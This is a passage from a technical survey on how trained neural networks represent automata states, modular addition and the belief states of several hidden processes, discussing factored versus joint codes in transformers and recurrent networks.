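In the simplex, linear probes read both parity and the remainder modulo 3 perfectly, yet the edit fails. The recipe changes the code for 3 from (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) to (⅓, −⅓, ⅓, ⅔, ⅓, −⅓). The parity probe now reads "even", but the coordinate for 3 is still the largest, so the network still outputs 3. If each tick only moves every coordinate's value along by one place, the probe's reading will always be the opposite of the output's actual parity.

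The edit fails because the simplex contains both of the other codes. Its five dimensions divide into a line that holds the sign, a plane that holds the triangle and a plane that holds the hexagon, and each of the three updates separately at every tick. The recipe changes only the sign, so the hexagon, which by itself determines the whole count, stays at 3. A variable can therefore be easy to read and have a direction that updates independently, but editing that direction may still fail to change the variable.

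| Code | Dimensions | Linear probe reads parity | Linear probe reads remainder modulo 3 | Report after the parity edit at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Sign and triangle | 3 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Hexagon | 2 | No | No | 3 |

### How hidden states map to automaton states

Several studies have compared the hidden states of trained recurrent networks with the states of known minimal automata. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a network on each of about 500 random languages, whose automata had up to 14 states, and fitted decoders to predict the automaton's state from the hidden vector. Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones, but neither kind was very accurate, and accuracy was lower for larger automata.

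Decoding accuracy rose when Michalenko and colleagues merged certain states, so that the decoder no longer had to tell them apart. They merged two states at a time, choosing the pair that most improved accuracy, and usually needed only a few mergers to reach 90%. In a language of simple email addresses, for example, the first mergers joined states that matched the same run of letters at different places in the address. They concluded that the networks represented these groups, which they called superstates, rather than every state of the minimal automaton.

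Any two states of a minimal automaton give different answers after some continuation, so a network with identical hidden vectors for both would get that continuation wrong in one case. Either the networks had not fully learned their languages, or the vectors for these merged states differed too little for the decoders to detect. The superstates also aren't necessarily parts in the sense of the partition test. Merging arbitrary states usually makes the next state ambiguous, which is why Michalenko and colleagues described the result as a nondeterministic automaton.

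Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) later found much clearer separation in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. They trained 1,416 networks on 59 languages whose automata had up to 12 states. They used 50,000 training words for each language, while Michalenko and colleagues had used 1,000 strings, which may explain part of the difference. Among the 1,350 networks that classified at least 80% of words correctly, two linear methods, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, separated the hidden vectors by automaton state without error in 91% and 74% of cases respectively.

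These results don't favour a factored code over the alternatives, because a linear method can separate the six states of the counter modulo 6 in all three codes. In the hexagon, a straight line can cut off any one corner from the other five, although it can't separate the even corners from the odd ones. Both of these studies decoded whole states or the superstates that were easiest to decode. Finding out whether a network represents the parts of an automaton requires decoding the parts themselves and then editing them.

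Muškardin and colleagues also grouped the hidden vectors without using the automaton's states as labels. With k-means, which requires the number of clusters in advance, the clusters were pure (each corresponded to just one automaton state) in 58% of networks, but only when they allowed eight times as many clusters as the automaton had states. Some other methods produced purer clusters, partly because they produced so many. One found up to 1,500 clusters among about 2,500 vectors, leaving many clusters with hardly more than one vector. The automata extracted from pure clusters had superfluous states, and minimisation turned them into the automata that had generated the training data.

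The number of superfluous states can change while a network's behaviour stays the same. Merrill and Tsilivis kept training their networks after they reached perfect accuracy, which took only one or two epochs (passes through the training data). For six of the seven languages, the extracted automaton had fewer and fewer states before minimisation, apart from some sudden jumps. For the sixth language, they compared the same network after 2 and 20 epochs. It was perfectly accurate both times, but extracting the right automaton took far fewer strings after 20 epochs. One explanation they suggest is that training makes the weights larger, which pushes the neurons towards their extremes of +1 and −1 and makes the hidden state behave more like a discrete one.

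*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* examines how such mergers happen during training. Its main task is streaming parity, in which a network reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. The smallest automaton for this task has two states. Some recurrent networks with 100 neurons, trained on every sequence of up to ten symbols, also answered correctly for sequences of 10,000. Automata extracted during training showed two phases. First the network memorised the training data, with a separate state for each sequence, as in a tree. Then states merged, and when only finitely many remained, accuracy rose for all lengths at once.

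The paper explains the mergers by continuity. Suppose two sequences should have the same output, and the network already gets one of them right. Moving the other's hidden vector towards the correct one's moves its output towards the right answer, so training tends to bring the two vectors together. The theory predicts that two vectors can merge completely only if their sequences require the same output after every continuation in the training data. It also requires enough data, small initial weights and sufficiently long sequences. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged satisfied the first condition. But many pairs that could have merged didn't, so the final automaton had far more than two states before minimisation reduced it to two. Experiments with random automata gave similar results.

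Such leftover states can hide a decomposition. For example, a network that outputs only the XOR of the light and the door has a two-state minimal automaton, which cannot be split further. The network might still track the light and the door in separate directions that a researcher could read and edit one at a time. Its four groups of hidden vectors would then give a four-state automaton, which minimisation would reduce to two states by discarding the distinction between light and door. Training may also discard this distinction, since "on, closed" and "off, open" require the same output after every continuation, but the parity experiments suggest that such mergers are often incomplete. A researcher looking for modular features should therefore examine the automaton both before and after minimisation.

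### Shortcuts in transformers

State mergers are harder to find in transformers. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* repeats the state count for a one-layer transformer that does modular subtraction. States merge in its attention patterns (how much weight each position gives the others), but not clearly in its hidden layer. A transformer also doesn't have to update a state one symbol at a time. It processes all positions at once in a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of symbols.

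*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer can reproduce the states of any finite automaton. In one construction, the first layer works out what each pair of neighbouring symbols does to every possible state. The next layer combines two pairs into a block of four, and so on, so seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100 symbols. The intermediate layers in this construction hold rules that map states to states, so a researcher studying them would need to look for those rules rather than the automaton's current state.

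The second construction uses the Krohn-Rhodes cascade. Each component takes a small number of layers and passes its results to later components, so the depth depends on the size of the automaton but not on the length of the sequence. This works for solvable automata, those whose cascades need only flip-flops and counters modulo a prime. It doesn't work for an automaton that tracks every rearrangement of five objects, for example. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of constant depth and reasonable width can handle non-solvable automata at every sequence length. Even for solvable automata, the width in the proof grows at least exponentially with the number of states, so the construction doesn't indicate what a practical network would do.

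Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences. This shows that training can find some shortcut, but it doesn't show which one. Two of the automata aren't solvable, so the constant-depth cascade is unavailable for them. At a length of 100, the pairwise method would have been enough for any of the 19. Liu and colleagues say they don't claim that the trained networks match the constructions in their proofs.

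The researchers also looked inside some of the networks. In a task where an agent moves along a line with a wall at each end, they found attention heads (the components that move information between positions) that focused on the moments when the agent was at a wall. This fits a third construction, which finds the last contact with a wall and adds up the moves since then. But that construction is specific to this task and is not a Krohn-Rhodes cascade. The evidence is also limited to attention patterns, which the researchers did not edit to test whether the network relied on them. The study therefore proves that transformers could use cascade components, but does not establish whether trained ones do.

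Their failures suggest that some of the trained networks tracked variables that the automaton doesn't have. On parity, accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones, and it was worst when the number of ones had been rare in training. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. The networks probably counted the ones and then looked up whether the count was even, which fails for unfamiliar counts. A recurrent network trained on the same task made no such errors. Within the range of the training data, both kinds of network behave like the two-state automaton, but the first may store a count with a hundred possible values, while the recurrent network may store a single bit.

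### Modular addition with a prime modulus

Researchers have looked more closely at how networks add numbers modulo n. The network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. If we treat a as the current state of a counter and b as an input that moves it forward b steps, the network computes a single transition of an automaton with n states. If n is prime, this automaton has no non-trivial preserved partition, so it has no parallel decomposition.

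In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how small transformers do modular addition. The network had one layer and the modulus was the prime 113, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). The network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on several circles at once, each with its own frequency k, the number of times one goes round the circle while counting from 0 to 113. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle $\omega_k a$, where $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$.

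*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. For each of its frequencies, the network looks up the sine and cosine of $\omega_k a$ and $\omega_k b$, then combines them:

$$\cos \omega_k(a+b) = \cos \omega_k a \cos \omega_k b - \sin \omega_k a \sin \omega_k b$$

$$\sin \omega_k(a+b) = \sin \omega_k a \cos \omega_k b + \cos \omega_k a \sin \omega_k b$$

The output layer scores each possible answer c by summing $\cos \omega_k(a+b-c)$ over all the frequencies. The sum is highest when c is the correct remainder. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies to see how the output changed.

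Since 113 is prime, the circle for every frequency has 113 different points, one for each number. A single circle would therefore be enough to give the right answer, but only by a small margin, because the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours on the circle would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so adding more circles widens the margin.

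McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, calculated how many circles this takes. They proved that if a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, and

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

then with probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other answer by more than δm. For n = 113, four frequencies give a lead of more than 0.4 with a probability of at least one half. For a modulus of about a million, twelve frequencies give a lead of more than 1.2 with the same probability. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found the same pattern in trained transformers and in simpler networks with learned input vectors.

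The circles are separately updated features in an automaton that doesn't split. Each circle's new angle depends only on its old angle and b. This doesn't contradict the partition test, because each circle is a complete counter modulo 113, not a smaller machine that does part of the work. Researchers also can't edit the circles independently, since the position on one determines the positions on all the others. Moving one circle to the angle for 20 and leaving the rest at the angles for 50 would produce a hidden state that doesn't correspond to any number, and the circles would support different answers.

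(These networks compute one addition and stop, so the experiments don't show that the circles would stay separate if a network had to update them over a long sequence.)

The task doesn't determine which frequencies a network uses. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for an odd prime modulus, a sufficiently wide two-layer network can add correctly with any non-zero frequencies, as long as its neurons have random phases (starting angles). According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies and ends up with one, which depends on the random initial weights. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore behave identically but have different features.

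They can also combine the same features differently. McCracken and colleagues describe two mechanisms that earlier researchers called the clock and the pizza. A clock adds the angles of a and b, as in the equations above. A pizza averages their two points on the circle. The average lies in a direction halfway between the points, but its length depends on how far apart they are, and therefore on the difference between a and b, which isn't needed for the answer. One network can contain both mechanisms.

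### When the modulus has factors

If a network's features followed the decomposition of its automaton, prime and composite moduli should lead to different features. The modulus 91, for example, is 7 × 13, so a network could add modulo 7 in one component and modulo 13 in another, then combine the results. This works because, by the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. If the first is 3 and the second is 10, the remainder modulo 91 must be 10.

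McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version of this method, with circles in place of exact remainders. They compare frequency 11 for the moduli 66 and 67. When the modulus is 66, adding 6 to a number takes it exactly once round the circle, so the circle has only six points, one for each remainder modulo 6. When the modulus is 67, adding 6 takes it only 66/67 of the way round, so numbers that are 6 apart are close neighbours instead of sharing a point, and the circle has 67 points.

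McCracken and colleagues call a set of such neighbours an approximate coset, and prove that a first-layer neuron with a single frequency is active only on a set of this kind. The approximation matters for modularity because each component in the exact theorem is smaller than the whole and independent of the others, while a circle with 67 points is neither smaller than the whole counter nor independent of the other circles.

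Their experiments also suggest that networks make little use of a modulus's factors. They trained networks on prime moduli, on powers of 2 such as 64 and 256, and on numbers with many factors. Only moduli with at least two different prime factors have a parallel decomposition, but the number of frequencies followed the same logarithmic curve for all three kinds of modulus. The only difference they mention is that frequencies dividing the modulus may have fewer neurons.

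He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, give a theoretical account that covers composite moduli. They analyse a two-layer network trained on every possible pair of inputs and prove that each neuron almost always settles on a single frequency. If the initial weights point in uniformly random directions, every non-zero frequency is equally likely.

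For addition modulo 91, there are 90 such frequencies. The 6 multiples of 13 give circles that carry only the remainder modulo 7, and the 12 multiples of 7 give circles that carry only the remainder modulo 13. The other 72 give circles with 91 different points. The theory predicts that four out of five neurons will respond to the whole number rather than to either remainder alone. Editing only the 6 circles specific to the remainder modulo 7 would fail to change that remainder, for the same reason as the parity edit in the simplex, because most of the network would still encode the old number.

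The result depends on an idealised setting. The neurons square their inputs, and each number arrives as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marks out the remainders modulo 7 and 13 as separate variables. Networks might behave differently if the two remainders changed at different times or affected different outputs. The automaton would still split in the same way, so its decomposition does not guarantee that a network will have a separate feature for each part.

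Separately updated features don't require a decomposition either, since the network for modulus 113 has several such features. But as with the counter modulo 8, at least one independent component must be as large as the whole counter, so even a network with many separate counters can't divide the counting among them.

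## Transformers trained on several hidden processes at once

In their 2026 experiments, Shai and colleagues ran five random processes side by side, gave every combination of outputs its own token, and trained transformers to predict the next token. These tokens were as arbitrary as the numbers in the theory of addition modulo 91, but the transformers did develop a separate small subspace for each process.

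The hidden processes have states, as automata do, but each step is partly random, so a network can't determine the current state from the tokens. It can at best track the probability of each state. It could store a separate set of probabilities for each process, or a single set that covers every combination of states.

### Belief states

A hidden Markov model is an automaton that emits tokens and moves between its states at random. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. Each token x has a matrix $T^{(x)}$. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. An observer who knows these matrices can calculate how probable each state is after any sequence of tokens. The resulting list of probabilities is the belief state, written as a row vector η. When token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

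$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\, \mathbf{1}}$$

The bold 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. This sum is the probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Mess3, a common test case, is a process with three states and three tokens, where each token is evidence for one of the states. In the version from the 2026 experiments, an observer starts with a probability of one third for each state. After the observer sees the first token, the probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the same token comes again, they become about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. Because the three probabilities sum to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

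In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and looked for this fractal in its final layer. They recorded the 64 numbers in the residual stream for every input and fitted a linear map from them to the correct belief state. The map picked out a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal, and it also worked on inputs left out of the fitting. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, which showed that the fractal was not an artefact of the method.

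They also trained a transformer on a process called Random-Random-XOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. An observer working out where the process is in this cycle can pass through 36 belief states. Many of these give the same probabilities for the next token and differ only in what they predict for later ones. The final layer did not contain the geometry of these belief states, but the activations of all the layers together did. Distances between belief states explained 95% of the variance in distances within this combined representation, while distances between next-token probabilities explained only 31%. The final layer only has to supply the next prediction, so it can lose distinctions that matter for later predictions and that other layers still hold.

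Good prediction does not require a linear representation. Shai, Marzen and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly without one, so the linear geometry is a finding about what training produces. They had not tested whether the network calculates its belief states by anything like Bayes' rule. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that it does so approximately (*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, 2025). Attention processes earlier tokens in parallel, so it can't apply the rule one token at a time. Instead, the first attention layer performs a restricted version of the update, which later layers refine.

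Similar representations appear in large language models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states well from all six, with peak R² values (the share of variance explained) between 0.83 and 0.99. Overwriting the activations with the code for a different belief state generally shifted the models' predictions to match. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a test on more realistic text, which was influenced by a hidden variable with eight states. A model trained on this text carried a noisier version of the belief state of an ideal observer, even though only the observer had access to the model that generated the text.

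All of these studies involve one hidden process at a time. Shai, Marzen and colleagues expected a network to need about as many dimensions as the smallest model of its data has states. They pointed out that a board game or natural language would require more dimensions than the residual stream has, so the network would have to compress its belief state. If the data come from several separate processes, one way to compress it is to keep a separate belief state for each process.

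### When separate belief states are enough

Suppose two hidden processes with $d_1$ and $d_2$ states produce a single stream of tokens. Together they have $d_1 d_2$ combined states, so each matrix $T^{(x)}$ has that many rows and columns. The processes are conditionally independent if, for every token x, this large matrix is the tensor product of two smaller ones:

$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)}$$

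The tensor product multiplies every entry of the first matrix by every entry of the second. Its entry for the first process moving from i to j and the second from k to l is the first matrix's (i, j) entry times the second's (k, l) entry. For a given token, neither process's state affects how the other moves.

For deterministic machines, this condition amounts to parallel decomposition. In the light and door machine, let a coin toss decide whether the next symbol is S or D. Write I for the matrix that leaves a component's state alone and F for the matrix that swaps its two states. Then

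$$T^{(S)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, F \otimes I, \qquad T^{(D)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I \otimes F$$

because S flips the light and leaves the door alone, while D does the reverse. In general, a deterministic automaton has exactly one non-zero entry in each row of each matrix, since each state has only one successor. The row of a tensor product for the pair (i, k) contains every product of an entry in row i of the first matrix and an entry in row k of the second. It can have only one non-zero entry if each of those two rows does. So each smaller matrix describes an automaton whose next state depends only on its own state and the symbol. Conversely, the matrices of two parallel components have a tensor product that describes the whole machine. (If some combinations of component states never occur, one can add them as unreachable states.)

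A click that could come from either the switch or the latch has the matrix $\tfrac{1}{2} F \otimes I + \tfrac{1}{2} I \otimes F$. This sum of tensor products isn't itself a tensor product, so separate records of the light and the door lose information after such a click.

Conditional independence makes separate records sufficient if the belief state starts as a product. This means that the probability of each combination of states is the first state's probability times the second's. When a token arrives, the numerator of Bayes' rule becomes

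$$(\eta_1 \otimes \eta_2)\,(T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)}) = (\eta_1 T_1^{(x)}) \otimes (\eta_2 T_2^{(x)})$$

because a sum over all pairs of old states separates into a sum over the first process's states times a sum over the second's. The denominator separates in the same way. The new belief state is therefore a product too, and one can calculate each part from its own previous value and the token. The same is true after any number of tokens.

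The starting belief state can also distinguish between decompositions that both pass the partition test. The light and door machine splits equally well into the light and the XOR of the two bits, with matrices proportional to $F \otimes F$ for S and $I \otimes F$ for D. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of ¾ that the light is on and, independently, ¾ that the door is open. The XOR is then true with probability ¼ if the light is on and ¾ if it is off. The belief state is a product of light and door but not of light and XOR, so the observer can keep separate records only for light and door.

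A belief state over d states has d − 1 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. A joint code for N processes therefore needs

$$D_{\text{joint}} = \prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1$$

dimensions, and a factored code needs

$$D_{\text{factored}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1)$$

For the light and the door, these numbers are 3 and 2. For five processes with three states each, they are 242 and 10.

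As long as the belief state is a product, the extra dimensions of the joint code add no information. If p is the probability that the light is on and q the probability that the door is open, the factored code holds p and q. The joint code holds the probabilities of the four combinations, which are equivalent to p, q and the product pq. A linear probe can read p and q from either code, but it can read pq only from the joint code. With five processes, 10 of the joint code's 242 dimensions describe single processes, and the other 232 hold interactions like pq.

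Shai and colleagues predict that transformers will use the smaller code and store each factor in its own subspace, at right angles to the others. They call this the factored world hypothesis.

### Five factors in one stream of tokens

Three of the five factors in the main experiment were Mess3 processes. The other two were Bloch Walks, which no finite hidden Markov model can produce, although a machine with a single quantum bit of memory can. A belief state for Mess3 is a point in a triangle, while the equivalent for a Bloch Walk is a point in a disc. Both have two dimensions and follow the same kind of update rule.

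At each step, the three Mess3 processes each emitted one of three sub-tokens and the two Bloch Walks each emitted one of four, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination had its own token, and a start-of-sequence token brought the vocabulary to 433. The network received only the token's number, with no indication that it stood for five separate outputs.

The transformers had one to four layers, one to four attention heads and a residual stream of 48 to 480 dimensions. Most of the reported results come from networks with four layers and three heads. The widest networks give the fairest comparison, because a residual stream with fewer than 242 dimensions is too small for the full joint code.

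Linear maps recovered the belief states of all five factors, and the errors shrank as the networks' predictions improved. Either code would produce this result, so Shai and colleagues also counted dimensions. They measured how many principal components (directions in order of decreasing variance) were needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations after the last layer. An untrained network needed about 100. Early in training, the number dropped below 10, then rose slightly and settled at 11. A joint code would have needed about 135, which is fewer than 242 because some of its directions vary very little. The networks with 480 dimensions also ended up close to the factored prediction, and sequence length made no meaningful difference.

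The researchers also tested whether each factor has its own subspace, which a total of 11 dimensions doesn't show. They varied the sub-tokens of one factor while keeping those of the other four fixed, and subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting to isolate the varied factor's effect. They then pooled the results from many settings and counted the dimensions again. The pooled activations for a single factor span two dimensions in a factored code, but could span up to 162 in a joint code, because there the effect of one factor depends on the states of the others.

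In the trained network, the dimension counts for the five factors added up to 14, and their pooled activations needed 12 dimensions. A perfect factored code would give 10 in both cases. Much of the excess came from two factors that needed about four dimensions each. In the untrained network, the sum of the separate counts was far larger than the pooled count, which means the factors shared most of their directions.

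The dimension counts can match even when the subspaces are not orthogonal, although Shai and colleagues treat a match as a sign that they are. For example, two lines at an angle of 30 degrees need one dimension each and two together. A second measurement therefore averaged the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, which gives 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. The two lines would score 0.75.

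For all ten pairs of factors, this overlap fell sharply during training, but only in the first two principal components of each factor. Those two components are enough to recover most of each factor's belief states, and the rest carry little variance. The factors' main subspaces are thus close to orthogonal, though the factors still overlap in some of the activity outside them.

The separation begins in the embeddings, the vectors that a transformer looks up for each token before the first layer. After training, the embeddings varied substantially in only about 12 dimensions. Recording the five sub-tokens separately takes exactly 12, with two for each sub-token that has three possible values and three for each that has four. Different principal components sorted the tokens by the sub-tokens of different factors. The embeddings had no such structure before training, so the network must have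 learned from the sequences alone which tokens shared a sub-token.

### Dependent factors and noisy tokens

Factors can influence one another and still be conditionally independent. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks in a chain. The first factor ran by itself. Each later factor had several versions, and the sub-token from the previous factor determined which version applied.

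This chain resembles a cascade decomposition, except that each factor depends on the previous factor's output rather than on that factor's hidden state. An observer can also determine that output from the token, so every matrix is still a tensor product. Similarly, the light whose switch works only while the door is open would be conditionally independent of the door if every symbol also indicated the door's position. The trained network again represented all five belief states, and about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance.

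Noise breaks conditional independence. Suppose a light is equally likely to be on or off and a door is equally likely to be open or closed. A token reports the state of both, but half the time a fault replaces it with one of the four possible reports at random. If the report is "on, open", it is correct with probability ⅝, and each of the other three states has probability ⅛. The light is therefore on with probability ¾, and the door is open with the same probability. If the two were independent given the report, the probability that the report is wrong about both would be 1/16. It is actually ⅛, because a single fault can corrupt both parts of the report.

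The researchers added this kind of fault to the five-factor source at rates from 0.1% to 50% of tokens. At every rate, the networks first compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though a factored code now lost information. At rates of up to 5%, they stayed near 10 dimensions. At 10% and above, they gradually used more dimensions as their predictions improved. Even at the highest rates, the spread of variance across dimensions still looked more like that of a factored code than that of a joint one.

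Recurrent networks gave less clear results. An ordinary recurrent network with 32 hidden dimensions needed 10 components for about 95% of the variance, but one with 64 needed about 16. An LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains) with 32 dimensions behaved like an ordinary recurrent network of roughly twice its size. None of these networks was large enough to hold the joint code, so their low component counts are weak evidence that training favours factoring. An ordinary recurrent network with 256 dimensions was large enough, and its variance was still distributed much more like that of a factored code than a joint one. Linear maps recovered all five factors from every network. Shai and colleagues leave open why transformers separate the factors more sharply.

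### Other explanations for the low dimension

The results are strong evidence that a transformer can discover several hidden processes in a stream of arbitrary tokens and represent them in nearly separate subspaces. It is less certain why this happens, and therefore whether it would happen with other data. The two alternative explanations below are untested criticisms, not published findings.

One possibility is that the output layer favours a factored code regardless of how the network tracks its belief states. Each token x specifies a sub-token $z_n$ for every factor. In the experiment with independent factors, the correct probability of a token is therefore a product of five probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

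$$\log \Pr(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{5} \log \Pr(z_n)$$

A transformer's output layer rescales the final activations and takes weighted sums of them to give each token a score. These scores are log-probabilities, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. The correct scores fill at most 12 dimensions, two for each Mess3 process and three for each Bloch Walk. A network could use a joint code in its middle layers and convert it into these scores at the end. The main dimension counts were measured just before the output layer, where five belief states would fill 10 dimensions. The observed counts of 11 and 12 are too close to both 10 and 12 to show whether the final activations hold the five belief states or only the scores for the next token.

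The choice of processes makes these two possibilities harder to distinguish. Balcells and colleagues note that the belief state of a Mess3 process and its next-token probabilities determine each other linearly, so a linear probe cannot distinguish which one a network represents. The same is true of a Bloch Walk, because its four next-token probabilities give both coordinates of the point in the disc. A better test would use factors like Random-Random-XOR, in which some belief states differ only in their predictions for later tokens. Balcells and colleagues included processes in which next-token probabilities do not determine the belief state. In two of the families they designed, the models' activations predicted the belief state better than the true next-token probabilities did.

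The output layer might also explain why arbitrary symbols led to separate factors in this experiment but not in the theory of addition modulo 91. An addition network only has to give the correct number the highest score, which many different codes can achieve. But a network that predicts random processes well has to get the probability of every token right, and those probabilities have a factored form.

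There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so traces of a joint code from the middle layers should remain at the end unless later layers cancel them. Shai and colleagues also argue that the factored embeddings suggest the network uses the separate subspaces throughout its layers. But a token's embedding contains nothing about earlier tokens, so it can't show how the network stores what it has inferred from the sequence. Counting dimensions in the middle layers would give more direct evidence. Editing one factor's subspace and observing the effect would too, and Ehrlich and colleagues later did this with interacting processes.

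In the experiments with noise, the correct log-probabilities were no longer an exact sum, but the networks still began with about 10 dimensions. Shai and colleagues attribute this to a built-in bias towards factoring. They argue that a network without this bias would have no reason to temporarily use a code that makes its predictions worse.

But a more general bias towards simple solutions could have the same effect. Networks may first learn whatever improves their predictions most, and tracking the state of each factor probably helps more than tracking how errors about different factors are correlated. The networks trained without noise also went through a stage with fewer than 10 dimensions, which is too few for all five belief states, before they reached 11. They seem to add dimensions as these become useful. If so, with noise the same process would continue past 10.

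A shortage of space can't explain why the networks with 480 dimensions use so few of them. The researchers also trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, so no explicit penalty pushed the networks towards small solutions. To distinguish a bias towards factoring from a bias towards simplicity, one could train networks on data whose most useful low-dimensional summary is not factored. For example, the next token might depend mainly on whether two hidden variables agree, and only slightly on either variable alone. A network biased towards simplicity should learn the agreement first, while one biased towards factoring should begin with a subspace for each variable.

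Shai and colleagues describe their transformers as relatively small and call it plausible, but not established, that larger models factor their representations in the same way. Their test of varying one factor at a time requires control over the source of the data, which nobody has for natural text. They expect researchers will need new tools to find the subspace for each factor when the factors are not known in advance. Balcells and colleagues worked with large language models but gave them one process at a time, and they leave factored processes to future work.

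## Interacting factors, hidden outputs and edits to one factor

The hidden processes in the experiments by Shai and colleagues either ran independently or influenced one another in one direction along a chain. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on processes that influence each other in both directions. They also edited the network's representation of one process in the middle of a run to test whether the network's predictions depend on that representation in the right way.

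### Two machines that respond to each other

Suppose Ann and Ben exchange messages, and each has a mood that nobody else can see. When Ann receives a message, the message and her mood together set the probabilities of her reply and of her next mood. Ben works the same way. Each is a transducer whose output is the other's input.

An observer who reads every message can track Ann's and Ben's moods separately. Ben's mood affects Ann only through the messages he sends her, so once the observer has taken those into account, Ben's mood gives no further information about Ann's.

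The mathematics follows the same reasoning. In one step, Ann receives x and replies y, then Ben receives y and writes his next message x′. If Ann's mood changes from r to r′ and Ben's from s to s′, the probability of the step is

$$T^{(y|x)}_{r \to r'} \; U^{(x'|y)}_{s \to s'}$$

where T describes Ann and U describes Ben. The observed token is the pair (x, y). With x and y fixed, the T term depends only on Ann's moods, and the U term depends only on Ben's moods and on x′. The message x′ won't appear until the next token, so for now it belongs to Ben's hidden state. The matrix for each token is then a tensor product:

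$$V^{(xy)} = T^{(y|x)} \otimes \mathcal{U}^{(x|y)}$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ describes Ben's mood and the message he has written but the observer has not yet read. This is the previous section's condition for conditional independence, so separate belief states remain sufficient if they start out independent.

Everything that passes between these two machines appears in the token, unlike in the example of the light and door that depend on each other. There, each component responds to the other's state, and the input symbols don't reveal that state, so the system has neither a parallel nor a cascade decomposition into a light and a door.

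The unread message makes Ben's part of the code larger. With |R| moods for Ann, |S| moods for Ben and |X| possible messages from Ben, a joint code needs |R||S||X| − 1 dimensions and a factored code needs |R| + |S||X| − 2. The message also carries information from one step to the next. If Ann and Ben had no moods and each usually repeated the last message, the conversation would still stay on one subject for long stretches. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that two machines without memory can produce a process with memory, which is impossible when influence runs in only one direction.

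### Every process is a loop

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that every process that emits pairs of symbols is equivalent to two transducers in a feedback loop. The proof starts by dividing the probability of the next pair into two terms:

$$\Pr(x_t, y_t \mid \text{past}) = \Pr(y_t \mid \text{past}) \; \Pr(x_t \mid y_t, \text{past})$$

One transducer emits y with the probabilities in the left-hand term, and the other reads y and emits x with the probabilities in the right-hand term. Both terms depend only on symbols that have already appeared, and every behaviour with this property has a transducer that produces it. The proof does not limit the transducers' memory, and they may have to store the whole history.

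The resulting split can be useless. Suppose a counter modulo 8 emits (1, 1) whenever it reaches 0 and (0, 0) at all other ticks. The transducer that emits y still has to count to eight, so the loop consists of the original counter and a transducer that emits x by copying y.

The theorem also assumes that someone has already divided each token into an x and a y. If a network receives six arbitrary tokens, they can be arranged as pairs of a two-valued symbol and a three-valued one in 60 ways, each with its own loop. The order of the machines also affects how many dimensions each code needs. In one loop that Ehrlich and colleagues studied, the factored code needs 5 dimensions and the joint code needs 11. If the other machine goes first, each token pairs the same symbols with an offset of one step, and the codes need 9 and 17 dimensions.

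So a factored description always exists once someone has divided the observations, and its existence is no more informative than that of a Krohn-Rhodes cascade. Ehrlich and colleagues say that the usefulness of such a description depends on how complex its factors are. Evidence for modular features has to come from finding small factors and showing that a trained network represents them. Ehrlich and colleagues add that a process may have several factorisations, as the light and door machine does, and that it is an open question which one a transformer favours.

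### Reading the two belief states

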